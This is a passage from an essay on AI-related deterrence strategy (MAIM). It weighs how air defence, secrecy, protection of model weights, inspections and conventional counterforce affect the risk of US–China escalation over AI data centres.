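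Air defence reveals less about what a cluster is for, but it may make an eventual attack larger. If half of all missiles get through, five missiles give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one hit. If only one in ten gets through, the attacker needs 29 for a 95% chance. Some attackers would give up, but one that went ahead would fire a salvo that looked much more like the start of a general war.

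Secrecy hides innocent intentions as well as targets, which worsens the misjudgements that AI Frontiers warns of. Mazarr wants the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. Each part of that advice makes sense for one country, but if both countries successfully hid parts of their infrastructure, neither would have the knowledge about the other that he thinks would calm it.

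Protecting model weights from theft has a similar drawback. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state able to steal its rival's best model may never fall far behind, and so may never need to bomb anything. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale and predicts that the top two levels will be hard to reach. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach level five. But weak security would not reliably keep the peace, because a thief also needs enough chips to run and improve the model it steals.

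Inspection is the one measure on this list that could show a rival that its fears were mistaken. Inspectors would also learn where the important chips were, so a government that expected an attack might refuse to admit them. Delaney recommends research on verification whatever one thinks of MAIM, because any agreement to slow down would need it. A promise not to attack, such as Mazarr proposes, is easier to make but comes without proof, and a frightened government could break it without warning.

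The defender can also threaten severe retaliation for any sabotage. The commenter calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. The threat could protect a data centre without physical fortification, but the defender would be promising to escalate if deterrence failed.

Governments will probably protect some data centres whatever strategists recommend. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls keeping compute running a national security priority, because government and defence work increasingly depends on it and an outage could spread to other critical systems. A rival that saw backup sites and stronger defences would have to decide whether to believe this ordinary explanation for them.

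### Conventional counterforce with a nuclear backstop

Even if a state threatens only a rival's compute, the rival may fear for its nuclear forces if that state has thousands of accurate missiles. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, argue that in East Asia such missiles could make nuclear war less likely. They want the United States and its allies to deter nuclear threats mainly with conventional counterforce and to reserve American nuclear weapons for the most extreme cases.

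Part of Seitz and Sukin's case concerns allies such as South Korea, which has little say over American nuclear weapons and has to worry that Washington will either abandon it or drag it into a nuclear war. South Korea has its own conventional missiles and aircraft, so it would have a real part in planning their use. It might also conclude that it doesn't need its own nuclear arsenal. Seitz and Sukin cite wargames in which extra American conventional forces seemed likely to strengthen deterrence of China, while extra nuclear weapons did not.

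Seitz and Sukin expect conventional weapons to threaten mainly mobile missiles in their garrisons, and they expect missiles in silos to survive. They argue that because conventional forces can't reliably threaten China's whole arsenal, Beijing would have less reason to build more warheads than if it feared an American nuclear first strike, and would be less likely in a war to mistake attacks on its radars for preparation for a nuclear attack.

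Snyder's calculations make that last point doubtful for silos within Tomahawk range. If Chinese planners believe him, a buildup meant to reassure them could alarm them instead.

Seitz and Sukin admit that the balance is different for North Korea, because an attack might badly damage or even eliminate its smaller arsenal, and that this could create pressure to fire early. They think the danger is smaller than it looks because North Korea worries most about American nuclear weapons. They also want the allies to make clear that they are not seeking to overthrow North Korea's government.

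Their argument gives little help to anyone who wants to disarm China before bombing its data centres. Beijing can take reassurance from it only as long as conventional weapons can't disarm China. It also assumes that American forces are responding to aggression against an ally, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first to stop a project that had not yet harmed anyone. Some of their advice, such as avoiding missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, would still suit a government that threatened only compute. But they expect China to stay calm partly because it would see American operations as serving limited conventional aims, and Beijing might not see the destruction of its main AI project as a limited aim.
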